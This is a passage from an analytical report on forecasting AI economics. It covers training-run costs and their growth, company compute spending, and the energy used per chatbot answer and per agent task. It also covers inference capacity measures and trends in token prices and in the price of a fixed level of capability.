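The cost estimates are less reliable for Google's TPU chips. Google had never sold them, so Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of a manufacturing cost ($2,200 to $2,650) and the price of a GPU with equal performance ($9,800 to $12,100). This gave about $5,000 per chip for every generation. Excluding the models trained on TPUs raises the estimated growth rate to about 3.0 times a year (2.4 to 3.7), but leaves only 22 models.

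Later figures also point to faster growth. The 2024 trend implied that the most expensive training run would cost about $300 million in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released that month, cost $500 million to train. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the highest training cost grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, without explaining the method. Some of the change may come from a difference in the models sampled. The older trend starts in 2016 and includes game-playing and image models, while the same dashboard's figure for growth in training compute, 5 times a year, covers only language models since 2020. For the largest language models, cost growth of 3 to 3.5 times a year now looks like a better estimate than 2.4.

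Individual entries in Epoch AI's cost table need checking before fitting a trend to them. The table lists Google's FLAN at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $200,000, and PaLM, seven months later, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $3 million. By these figures PaLM cost twelve times as much per FLOP, which is hard to believe for two models from the same company.

### Where the money goes

In an average final run, chips account for 44 percent of the amortised cost, the rest of the servers for 29 percent, networking for 17 percent and energy for 9 percent. The BLOOM example splits almost the same way (45, 30, 17 and 8 percent). This is weak confirmation, because the server and network factors are nearly constant and largely fix the proportions in advance.

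Cottier and colleagues applied the full-development method to four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost, staff 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. (The June 2024 summary gives 67 percent as the upper figure for hardware.) The staff estimates are rough. For most of the models, Cottier and colleagues counted the people credited on the technical report, assumed that each typically spent a fifth of their working time on the model, and multiplied by a median pay of $330,000, including equity. Gemini Ultra, with 941 contributors, has the highest percentage for staff. Without equity, staff made up 19 to 33 percent.

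Staff may make up a smaller share of a company's total costs than of the cost of developing a single model. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute made up 54 to 62 percent of costs at three AI companies, and staff less than 25 percent. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't contradict the shares for a single model.

Because energy is such a small part of the cost, the price of electricity hardly affects a cost forecast. If that price doubled, an average final run would cost 9 percent more. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of a whole data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if the operating cost were all electricity, a year of it would be 2.4 percent of the initial cost.

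### Four figures that people confuse

A model's reported cost may refer to the final training run, all the research behind it, the purchase price of the cluster, or the company's annual compute bill. These amounts differ by a factor of more than 100.

| What the figure covers | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | GPT-4 | $40 million |
| Hardware for the model's whole development, amortised | GPT-4 | $90 million |
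| Purchase price of the cluster | GPT-4 | $800 million |
| A year's research and development (R&D) compute | OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion |
| A year's total compute bill | OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion |

The cluster's price is 20 times the cost of the run because the chips had lost some of their value before it started and kept most of the rest afterwards. Chips that have already lost 40 percent of their value lose only about 5 percent of their original price during a three-month run. The amortised figure is the right one for the cost of a single model, though the purchase price matters for working out who can afford to enter the field.

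The gap between the final run and all research is harder to estimate. To estimate the compute used to develop one model, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the final run's compute by a factor of between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They had little evidence for this range. The smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14 percent to the compute of the main run, but this is only a minimum because it leaves out failures and other experiments. OPT-175B's developers said the total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run, and BLOOM's figures imply a factor of about 2.7.

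Company accounts suggest a much larger factor. According to press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors, it spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, amortised over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it put that year's actual research spending at $2 billion and total R&D compute at $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, a tenth of that total.

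GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that went to final training runs. Epoch AI assumed that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about $390 million, but a different guess about this one cluster would change the share considerably. Even at twice the estimate, final runs would take only a fifth of the R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

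Denain and Wu found that final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute at two Chinese companies that disclosed it before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a single video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million.

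These shares imply that R&D compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, which is entirely above Cottier and colleagues' range. This is partly because a company's research budget also covers work that contributes to no particular model. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending.

The compute used for final training runs can fall while the total used for research and development rises. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but probably more to develop, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

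The best-known misreading concerns V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek said that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with American companies' total spending and concluded that DeepSeek had matched them for around a thousandth of the money.

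A fair comparison is between final runs priced at the same hourly rate. Llama 3.1 405B took 9 to 13 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's V3, on chips with the same peak speed. V3 was still a big improvement in efficiency within half a year. If DeepSeek spent 4 to 10 times as much on research as on its final run, as the other three companies did, its compute for V3 cost something like $25 million to $58 million.

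### Company compute bills up to late 2026

Because developers now disclose less about individual runs, company accounts have become one of the better sources on spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

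Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing support this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure spending at $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, a rise of 3.8 times. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that spending for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent. The nine-month total was therefore about $18.8 billion, or 4.29 times the earlier level, which leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

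| Period | Anthropic's compute bill | At a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.43 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $4.7 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.8 billion | $39 billion |

The yearly rate more than doubled between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter. That is faster than growth of 4 times a year, but one quarter is too short to establish a new trend.

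A company's total bill is a poor proxy for what it spends on research. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of the first-half bill on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, about five times as much as a year earlier. The total bill grew less than fourfold over the same period. Anthropic runs all its work on shared machines and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

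The two companies' bills aren't directly comparable either. Both sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales, whereas OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not.

### How much compute a dollar buys

To convert spending into compute, a forecaster needs the growth rate of performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates it at 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Using data on 24 kinds of AI chip, it divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

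Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the data include only one change of generation, the average growth rate depends a good deal on the dates chosen. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year.

Epoch AI also measures prices differently for different chips. For Google's TPUs, it counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and for Nvidia's chips, it counts what customers pay Nvidia. The TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but much of that difference is Nvidia's profit margin. A shift in sales towards TPUs would therefore raise average performance per dollar even if no chip got better or cheaper.

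The gain of 49 percent a year roughly fits the other trends. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must grow by a factor of 3.4, close to the 3.5 in Epoch AI's dashboard. This may not be independent confirmation, since Epoch AI could have derived one number from the others. The gain is equivalent to 0.17 powers of ten a year, so using it as the depreciation rate in the amortisation formula would change the result only slightly.

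### What a 2026 frontier run costs

Epoch AI's cost table ends with Grok 4 in July 2025, so it gives no cost for the closed frontier models of 2026. Company budgets allow a rough guess. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of that went to final training runs, those runs cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in total. The percentages come from other companies in earlier years, and the $5.93 billion includes work that isn't research.

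Extrapolating from GPT-4's $40 million gives a similar spread. By spring 2026, the most expensive run would have cost about $0.6 billion if costs had grown by 2.4 times a year, and about $1.8 billion if they had grown by 3.5 times. The budget estimate is too imprecise to show which rate is right, particularly because it covers several runs at just one company, Anthropic, and reflects what it was billed, which may be well above the amortised cost of the hardware.

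## Estimating the energy of an answer

A trained model uses little electricity to answer a short question. Most recent estimates lie between 0.2 and 0.4 watt-hours, which a 2,000-watt kettle uses in less than a second. An older, widely quoted estimate was ten times higher. A long job by an AI agent can use hundreds of times as much electricity as a short answer. Forecasters multiply such figures by billions of requests, so they need to know how people arrived at each estimate.

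### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model answers in two stages. During *prefill* it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. During *decoding* it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) say in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that decoding often accounts for most of the energy.

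Different parts of the chip limit the speed of the two stages. In prefill, the chip fetches a parameter from memory and applies it to every token of the prompt, so the limit is how fast it can do arithmetic. In decoding for a single user, the chip does only about two operations with each parameter before it has to fetch it again for the next token, so it spends most of its time fetching. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, works through a case in which the memory delivers 64 terabytes a second and the model needs 21 gigabytes per token. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ceiling of about 3,047 tokens a second for one user, which faster arithmetic wouldn't raise.

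The server still draws power while the arithmetic units wait. The remedy is *batching*, or serving many users together. All of them need the same parameters, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for every user's next token. The users then share the energy spent on fetching parameters and keeping the server running.

Results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, published in November 2026 by the organisation behind the MLPerf benchmark, indicate the size of the effect. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system produced 804 tokens a second when it handled five requests at a time and 48,929 when it handled 1,536, a 61-fold increase. Each user's speed fell from 161 tokens a second to 32, and the slowest tenth of requests waited at least 9.2 seconds for a first token, up from 0.2. The paper gives no power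 readings, but even if the busier system drew three times as much power, each token would take about a twentieth of the energy.

Batching has limits. Nvidia's *Metrics*, a guide to inference benchmarks, explains that total output rises with the number of requests until the chips are saturated, after which it may fall. Each conversation also needs its own memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache. This cache grows with the conversation and, unlike the model's parameters, generally can't be shared between users, so a server can handle fewer long conversations at once than short ones.

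### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the energy of a typical ChatGPT query from its compute. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes, because training also involves computing how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, ran on H100s and used 100 billion parameters for each token.

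| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 × 100 billion parameters × 500 tokens | 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Time at peak speed | 10¹⁴ FLOP ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 0.1 seconds on one H100 |
| Time at 10 percent utilisation | 0.1 seconds ÷ 0.1 | 1 second |
| Average power, including server and cooling | 1,500 watts × 0.7 | 1,050 watts |
| Energy | 1,050 watts × 1 second ÷ 3,600 | 0.29 watt-hours |

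The "one second" is the answer's share of a chip's time. The user waits longer because the chip also works on many other answers during the wait.

Epoch AI chose several inputs to err on the high side. Its best guess for GPT-4o was 200 billion parameters in total, but it used 400 billion and assumed that a quarter of them were active. It also assumed answers of 500 tokens, although answers in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged about 260. Other plausible inputs give estimates from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

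The utilisation figure has the most indirect support. Epoch AI checked it against cloud companies' prices for running Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download and host, which ought to keep profit margins low. A million output tokens cost $3.50 on average. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so $3.50 pays for 1.75 hours, and the chip would have to generate 159 tokens a second to produce a million in that time. That is 6 percent of its peak for 8-bit numbers, or 13 percent of its peak for 16-bit numbers. The energy calculation uses the 16-bit peak, so the utilisation figure of 10 percent looks reasonable. Using 13 percent would lower the result to 0.22 watt-hours. The check assumes that the companies made no profit. If they did, utilisation was higher and each answer took less energy.

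The table also omits the prompt, which is fine for a typed question but not for an uploaded document. Epoch AI estimated that a 10,000-token prompt, about the length of a long magazine article, would raise the total to around 2.5 watt-hours, and that a 100,000-token prompt would raise it to almost 40. By these estimates, reading a token in the shorter prompt takes roughly a third as much energy as writing one, which fits the mechanics of prefill. At 100,000 tokens, the energy per token read nearly doubles, because the model relates every token of the prompt to every other, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Developers have found ways to reduce this computation. Google offers models that accept prompts of a million tokens or more, which would hardly be practical otherwise.

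### Where the 3 watt-hours came from

The earlier figure comes from a 2023 paper by Alex de Vries, who converted SemiAnalysis's estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs into energy. As Epoch AI reconstructs it, the calculation assumed a model with 175 billion parameters and a query with 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. That output is about 1,500 words, and few replies to ordinary questions are that long.

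De Vries's assumed answer length alone multiplies the energy by four compared with Epoch AI's estimate, and his assumed parameter count multiplies it by another 1.75. Together they account for a factor of seven out of the tenfold difference. He also assumed Nvidia's older A100 chips, which do less work per joule, running at full rated power. His figure wasn't absurd for early 2023, but writers kept quoting it after the models and chips had changed.

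The popular claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search is also weak because it relies on a figure for the search, 0.3 watt-hours, that Google published in 2009.

Some direct measurements were also high, for a different reason. One team measured about 4 watt-hours per query on BLOOM. The team's server received only 558 requests an hour and processed them without batching, so each request accounted for a large share of the energy used by a mostly idle machine. Oviedo and colleagues found the same problem in a test of Llama 3.1 70B that measured about 1 watt-hour per query. A measurement of that model under conditions closer to commercial use gave 0.05 watt-hours. Both numbers can be correct, but a forecast for a large chatbot should use the lower one.

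### What each published figure includes

Google published the most informative company figure. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) estimated that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. Their figure includes the energy used by Google's AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory in the same servers, machines kept idle for surges in demand, and the data centre's overhead. Counting only the AI chips that were actively working gave 0.10 watt-hours.

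The narrow figure is less than half of the full one, and omitted equipment may not explain the whole gap. Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that AI chips took 58 percent of the energy in Google's full account, which would be 0.14 watt-hours. Vahdat and Dean say that the full method also uses the chip utilisation Google achieves in practice, which can be far below the theoretical maximum. This probably explains the remaining 0.04 watt-hours between the chips' share and the narrow figure.

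Vahdat and Dean also report that the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Nobody outside Google has verified this. If it is right, the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, far more than Epoch AI's estimate for a GPT-4o query less than a year later. Google may have started from an unusually inefficient service, and changes in its models and in what people asked could also have moved the median. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the fall as a trend in hardware or algorithms and project that the median prompt will use 0.007 watt-hours after another year at the same rate.

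In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't say whether OpenAI had measured or estimated this figure, which models it covered or what equipment it included. The figure is compatible with the others, but without these details a forecaster can't adjust it for a different workload or a newer chip.

Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and have since published their study in the journal *Joule*, set out their method in full. Their formula is

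energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

where the tokens per second are those that the whole server writes for all its users, and 3.6 converts kilowatt-seconds to watt-hours. They drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE for three models with more than 200 billion parameters, each on a server of eight or ten H100s. The speeds came from Nvidia's benchmarks of fully loaded servers. The median was 0.31 watt-hours, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60.

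For example, an eight-H100 server running at 70 percent of its rated power draws 7.1 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.2 and 300-token answers, each query takes 0.31 watt-hours if the server generates about 2,300 tokens a second. If low demand reduced that to 230 tokens a second at the same power, each query would take 3.1 watt-hours.

For long answers, with a median of 5,000 tokens, Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median energy use of 3.91 watt-hours. This may well be too low, because their benchmark data stopped at 4,000 output tokens. Beyond that, they assumed that the server kept the same speed, although a growing key-value cache slows it down.

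| Figure | Watt-hours | What it counts | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | Estimated power of chips, servers and cooling | GPT-4o answer of 500 tokens |
| Altman | 0.34 | Not stated | "Average" ChatGPT query |
| Google, narrow | 0.10 | Active AI chips | Median Gemini text prompt |
| Google, full | 0.24 | Whole servers, idle machines and data-centre overhead | Median Gemini text prompt |
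| Oviedo and colleagues, short | 0.31 | Fully loaded servers and data-centre overhead | Answers with a median of 300 tokens |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long | 3.91 | Fully loaded servers and data-centre overhead | Answers with a median of 5,000 tokens |

The figures for short questions agree less well than they seem to. Google's figure includes idle machines, but the Microsoft median from Oviedo and colleagues doesn't. When they estimate the demand of a whole service, they add 31 percent for spare servers, networking and quiet hours. This raises their median to 0.41 watt-hours, 1.7 times Google's. The models and questions also differ, so the figures shouldn't be expected to match. Still, several methods put a short answer at a few tenths of a watt-hour, which seems solid for 2025. None of these figures cover image or video generation, which need separate estimates.

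### Why the median prompt is a poor guide to total use

Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries underestimates the total, because the average is higher than the median. A few queries use many times the median, and queries below the median can't offset them because none can use less than zero energy.

Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries underestimates the total. At the median of 0.31 watt-hours in the Microsoft study by Oviedo and colleagues, a billion queries a day would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours, but the study estimates 0.73. The 31 percent for spare capacity explains part of the gap, and the remaining factor of 1.8 is roughly the ratio of the average to the median. Epoch AI multiplied almost the same figure per query by a billion messages a day and got a continuous demand of 12.5 megawatts for ChatGPT, while the Microsoft total for a billion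 queries comes to 30 megawatts.

The gap between the average and the median widens when some users ask for long reasoning. If a tenth of the billion queries are long, Oviedo and colleagues estimate a total of 1.7 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 1.7 watt-hours per query. That is more than five times the median for short queries. The long queries use about 60 percent of the electricity, but the median for the whole service would hardly change because nine in ten queries are short.

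For the same reason, a company can truthfully report a falling median while its average rises. A forecast of total demand needs the average, or better, separate averages for short and long requests along with the share of each.

Efficiency improvements could offset some of this. Oviedo and colleagues expect that better models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. Mytton explains the lower end as the product of a factor of 1.5 from hardware, 2 from serving and 2.5 to 3 from the models. These gains are available only if operators adopt all of the changes and answer quality doesn't fall. In the Microsoft study's own projection for the mixed workload, efficiency measures only about halve energy use, from 1.7 gigawatt-hours to 0.8.

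### Agents that run for minutes or hours

An AI agent works towards a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, in many steps. It may search files, run tests, read the results and try again, so one request from the user may lead to hundreds of requests to the model. Oviedo and colleagues suggest treating each step as a separate query and adding up the output tokens.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35 output tokens a second. An agent writing at that speed for an hour would produce 126,000 tokens. At 3.91 watt-hours per 5,000 tokens, a first estimate of the energy used is about 100 watt-hours, roughly 300 times as much as for a short answer. An agent that often waits for its tools would use less, and several agents working in parallel would use more.

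The larger uncertainty is in how much input the agent processes. For each 1,000 tokens of output, Epoch AI assumes 8,000 tokens of input in general use and 25,000 or 128,000 in agentic work. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, processing 128,000 tokens from scratch would take more than 40 watt-hours at every step. But most of the input at each step is repeated from earlier steps. SemiAnalysis describes the reuse as extremely high, so operators keep the key-value cache and process only the new tokens. An agent's energy use therefore depends heavily on how often the server still has the right cache when the next step arrives.

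Measurements of agents in 2026 have mostly been of how many a system can serve with a given amount of power. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many a system can serve at once per megawatt of measured power while maintaining set response speeds. Energy per job is then the power per agent multiplied by the job's duration. For instance, if a system could serve 10,000 agents per megawatt, each would use 100 watts, and a half-hour job would use 50 watt-hours.

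Nvidia says its GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 on this benchmark. That figure is the seller's own and applies to one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at one of several speed targets. The benchmark replaces the agents' tools with simulated delays, typically of one second, and applies the same delays to every system. This makes the comparison of AI chips fair but leaves out the electricity the tools would use.

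The electricity that ordinary processors use to run tests and search files may not be negligible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*, this part of agentic work still lacks solid, repeatable benchmarks. The Microsoft study also excludes this electricity.

Mytton argues that energy per completed task would be a better unit than energy per query. This seems right for agents. If each attempt uses 50 watt-hours and half of the attempts fail, each completed task uses 100 watt-hours on average. The unit also ties energy to what the system can do, which a capability forecast needs anyway. But it works only if people agree on the tasks and on what counts as completing them.

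### Why FLOP/s misstates inference capacity

A forecaster who knows how many chips the world has could try to use their total FLOP/s to estimate how much inference they can do. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o used this method and corrected for memory limits with a single utilisation figure of 10 percent. The right correction varies across workloads and chips, because long contexts need more memory traffic per token, and memory and arithmetic performance improve at different rates in new chips.

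*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agentic requests a chip can serve at once from its arithmetic throughput, memory and links to other chips. Each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. By this measure, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, although its advantage in peak 8-bit FLOP/s is much smaller.

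Epoch AI then applied the index to its records of chip sales. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. They made up half of the peak compute in mid-2026 but about 73 percent of the agentic capacity.

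A forecast based on FLOP/s alone would therefore have missed a factor of 1.8 in one year. The total may grow more slowly the next year. In Epoch AI's model, the step from the GB300 to Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, is a factor of only 2.2, and the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier.

The index is calculated from specifications and ignores software quality. When Epoch AI checked it on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted output. The growth rate is unaffected if every chip falls short by half, but if software for the newest chips is less mature, true capacity has grown by less than 4.6 times. The index also uses a workload with a context of 262,000 tokens, which favours chips with plenty of fast memory. Short chats would probably show a smaller gain.

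The index also doesn't measure energy. A forecaster has to divide agents per chip by the power each chip draws to get agents per megawatt, and a GB300 draws more power than an H200. Epoch AI's factor of eight per chip therefore implies a factor of less than eight per megawatt, compared with Nvidia's "up to 20". The workloads and speed targets differ, but the lower figure is the safer starting point for a forecast.

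### What a forecaster has to record

A watt-hour estimate is usable later only if the choices behind it are reported with it. The published figures indicate how much each choice can matter.

| Choice | Example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Google's full account compared with active AI chips only | 2.4 |
| Workload | Answers of about 5,000 tokens compared with 300 | 13 |
| Average or median | Average compared with median, short queries in the Microsoft study | 1.8 |
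| Hardware | H100 compared with Blackwell, as Oviedo and colleagues convert between them | 2.8 |
| Date | Median Gemini prompt in May 2024 compared with May 2025 | 33 |

These ratios overlap, so multiplying them all together would count some effects twice. Google's 33-fold fall, for example, already includes any hardware changes during the year. A forecaster who adjusts an old figure for its date should not also adjust it for its chips.

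A usable entry for Google's figure would record 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in the Gemini app in May 2025, measured on Google's own fleet and covering the whole data centre, including idle machines. It would also record that Google doesn't disclose prompt lengths or the mix of models, so the figure is a poor basis for estimating the energy of anything other than a typical Gemini prompt.

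## Tracking the price of a given capability and the price of the frontier

A forecaster who asks how fast the price of AI is changing can get three different answers for the same year, depending on which price they track. The first is the price of a token. The second is the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price of a stated level of performance. The third is the price of using the best model on the hardest task it can do.

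| | At the start | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's price per million tokens | $10 | $10 | None |
| Cheapest way to do a job that takes a person one hour | 500,000 tokens at $10 per million: $5 | 500,000 tokens at $1 per million: $0.50 | 10 times cheaper |
| Best model on the hardest job it can do | One-hour job: $5 | Four-hour job, 4 million tokens at $10 per million: $40 | 8 times dearer |

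The relevant price depends on what is being forecast. A seller's revenue is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens sold. Whether software can do a task for less than a worker's wage depends on the price of a fixed capability. The first users of a new ability pay the frontier price, which a chart of the best scores doesn't show.

### The price of a token

Sellers charge one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. Many also discount cached input, which is text the server has already processed. To get a single price, people who track prices assume a mix of tokens, often three input tokens for every output token.

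That mix is a poor guide to what agents' tokens cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports coding runs in which about 90 percent of the tokens were cached input. Output made up less than 4 percent of the tokens but half of the bill, at list prices for the open-weight model Kimi K3. These shares imply that a cached token cost a tenth as much as a fresh input token, and an output token five times as much. The average token therefore cost about a third of the fresh-input price. The three-to-one mix gives twice the fresh-input price, about six times the actual average.

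The next choice is which models to track. An index that compares each model's price only with its own earlier price shows little change. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that such an index fell by only 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and the index misses the improvement.

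Sorting models into price tiers shows a faster decline. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or annual falls of 47 and 36 percent. Du also reports that prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. That averages a factor of 2.9 a year, faster than in either tier, so the figure probably comes from comparing an expensive early model with a cheap recent one.

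The prices customers pay can move differently again. Ramp, a corporate spending company, found that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents in September, according to Fortune (2026). March was the peak, so starting there exaggerates the trend. Customers also moved to cheaper models, and the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. If frontier models cost $1.20 per million tokens and others cost 30 cents (hypothetical prices), that shift alone would lower the average by 9 percent without any seller changing a price.

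### The price of a fixed level of performance

To build a fixed-capability series, a forecaster picks a benchmark and a score, finds every model that reaches that score at each date, and calculates what each costs to run on the benchmark. The series records the lowest cost at each date, and the slope of the logarithm of that cost over time gives the annual rate of decline.

Early versions of this method used the price per token and ignored how many tokens each model needed. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This works out to a factor of 19 a year. In 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks over three years and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending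 on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines all came in the most recent year, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

Ignoring token counts became a serious problem when reasoning models arrived, because two models can get the same score with very different amounts of reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

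| | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o4-mini, high reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort |
| Score | About 27 percent | About 27 percent |
| Output tokens for the benchmark | 43 million | 5 million |

GPT-5.2 needed 8.6 times fewer tokens, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, so each output token must have cost nearly three times as much. A price-per-token series would have shown a large increase even though the same result had become much cheaper.

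A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to a 5.2-fold fall per year (3^(12/8)). "Roughly three" could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5, so the annual fall could be anywhere from 4-fold to 6.5-fold. The estimate also comes from comparing two chosen models, and neither was necessarily the cheapest way to score 27 percent at the time.

### From single comparisons to a trend

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the prices on archived web pages. They then fitted

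log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where the logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient β₂ is the annual change in log price for models with the same score. A value of −1.8 in natural logarithms, for example, would mean that the price fell by a factor of six each year.

In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, is the best supported, with 138 prices for 93 models. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, is based on only 21 prices. Including every model cut the decline by almost half.

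The rate also varied with the score, with prices falling by a factor of 31 a year among models in the highest GPQA Diamond group and 1.7 in the lowest. The average rate would therefore be far too low for the highest group and far too high for the lowest.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises newer work at Epoch AI on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 47 percent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. The yearly factor was 7 to 10 on game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics. Roodman and Bye describe a five-year trend, but the measurements only start in 2023 and Epoch AI extrapolated the earlier part, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out.

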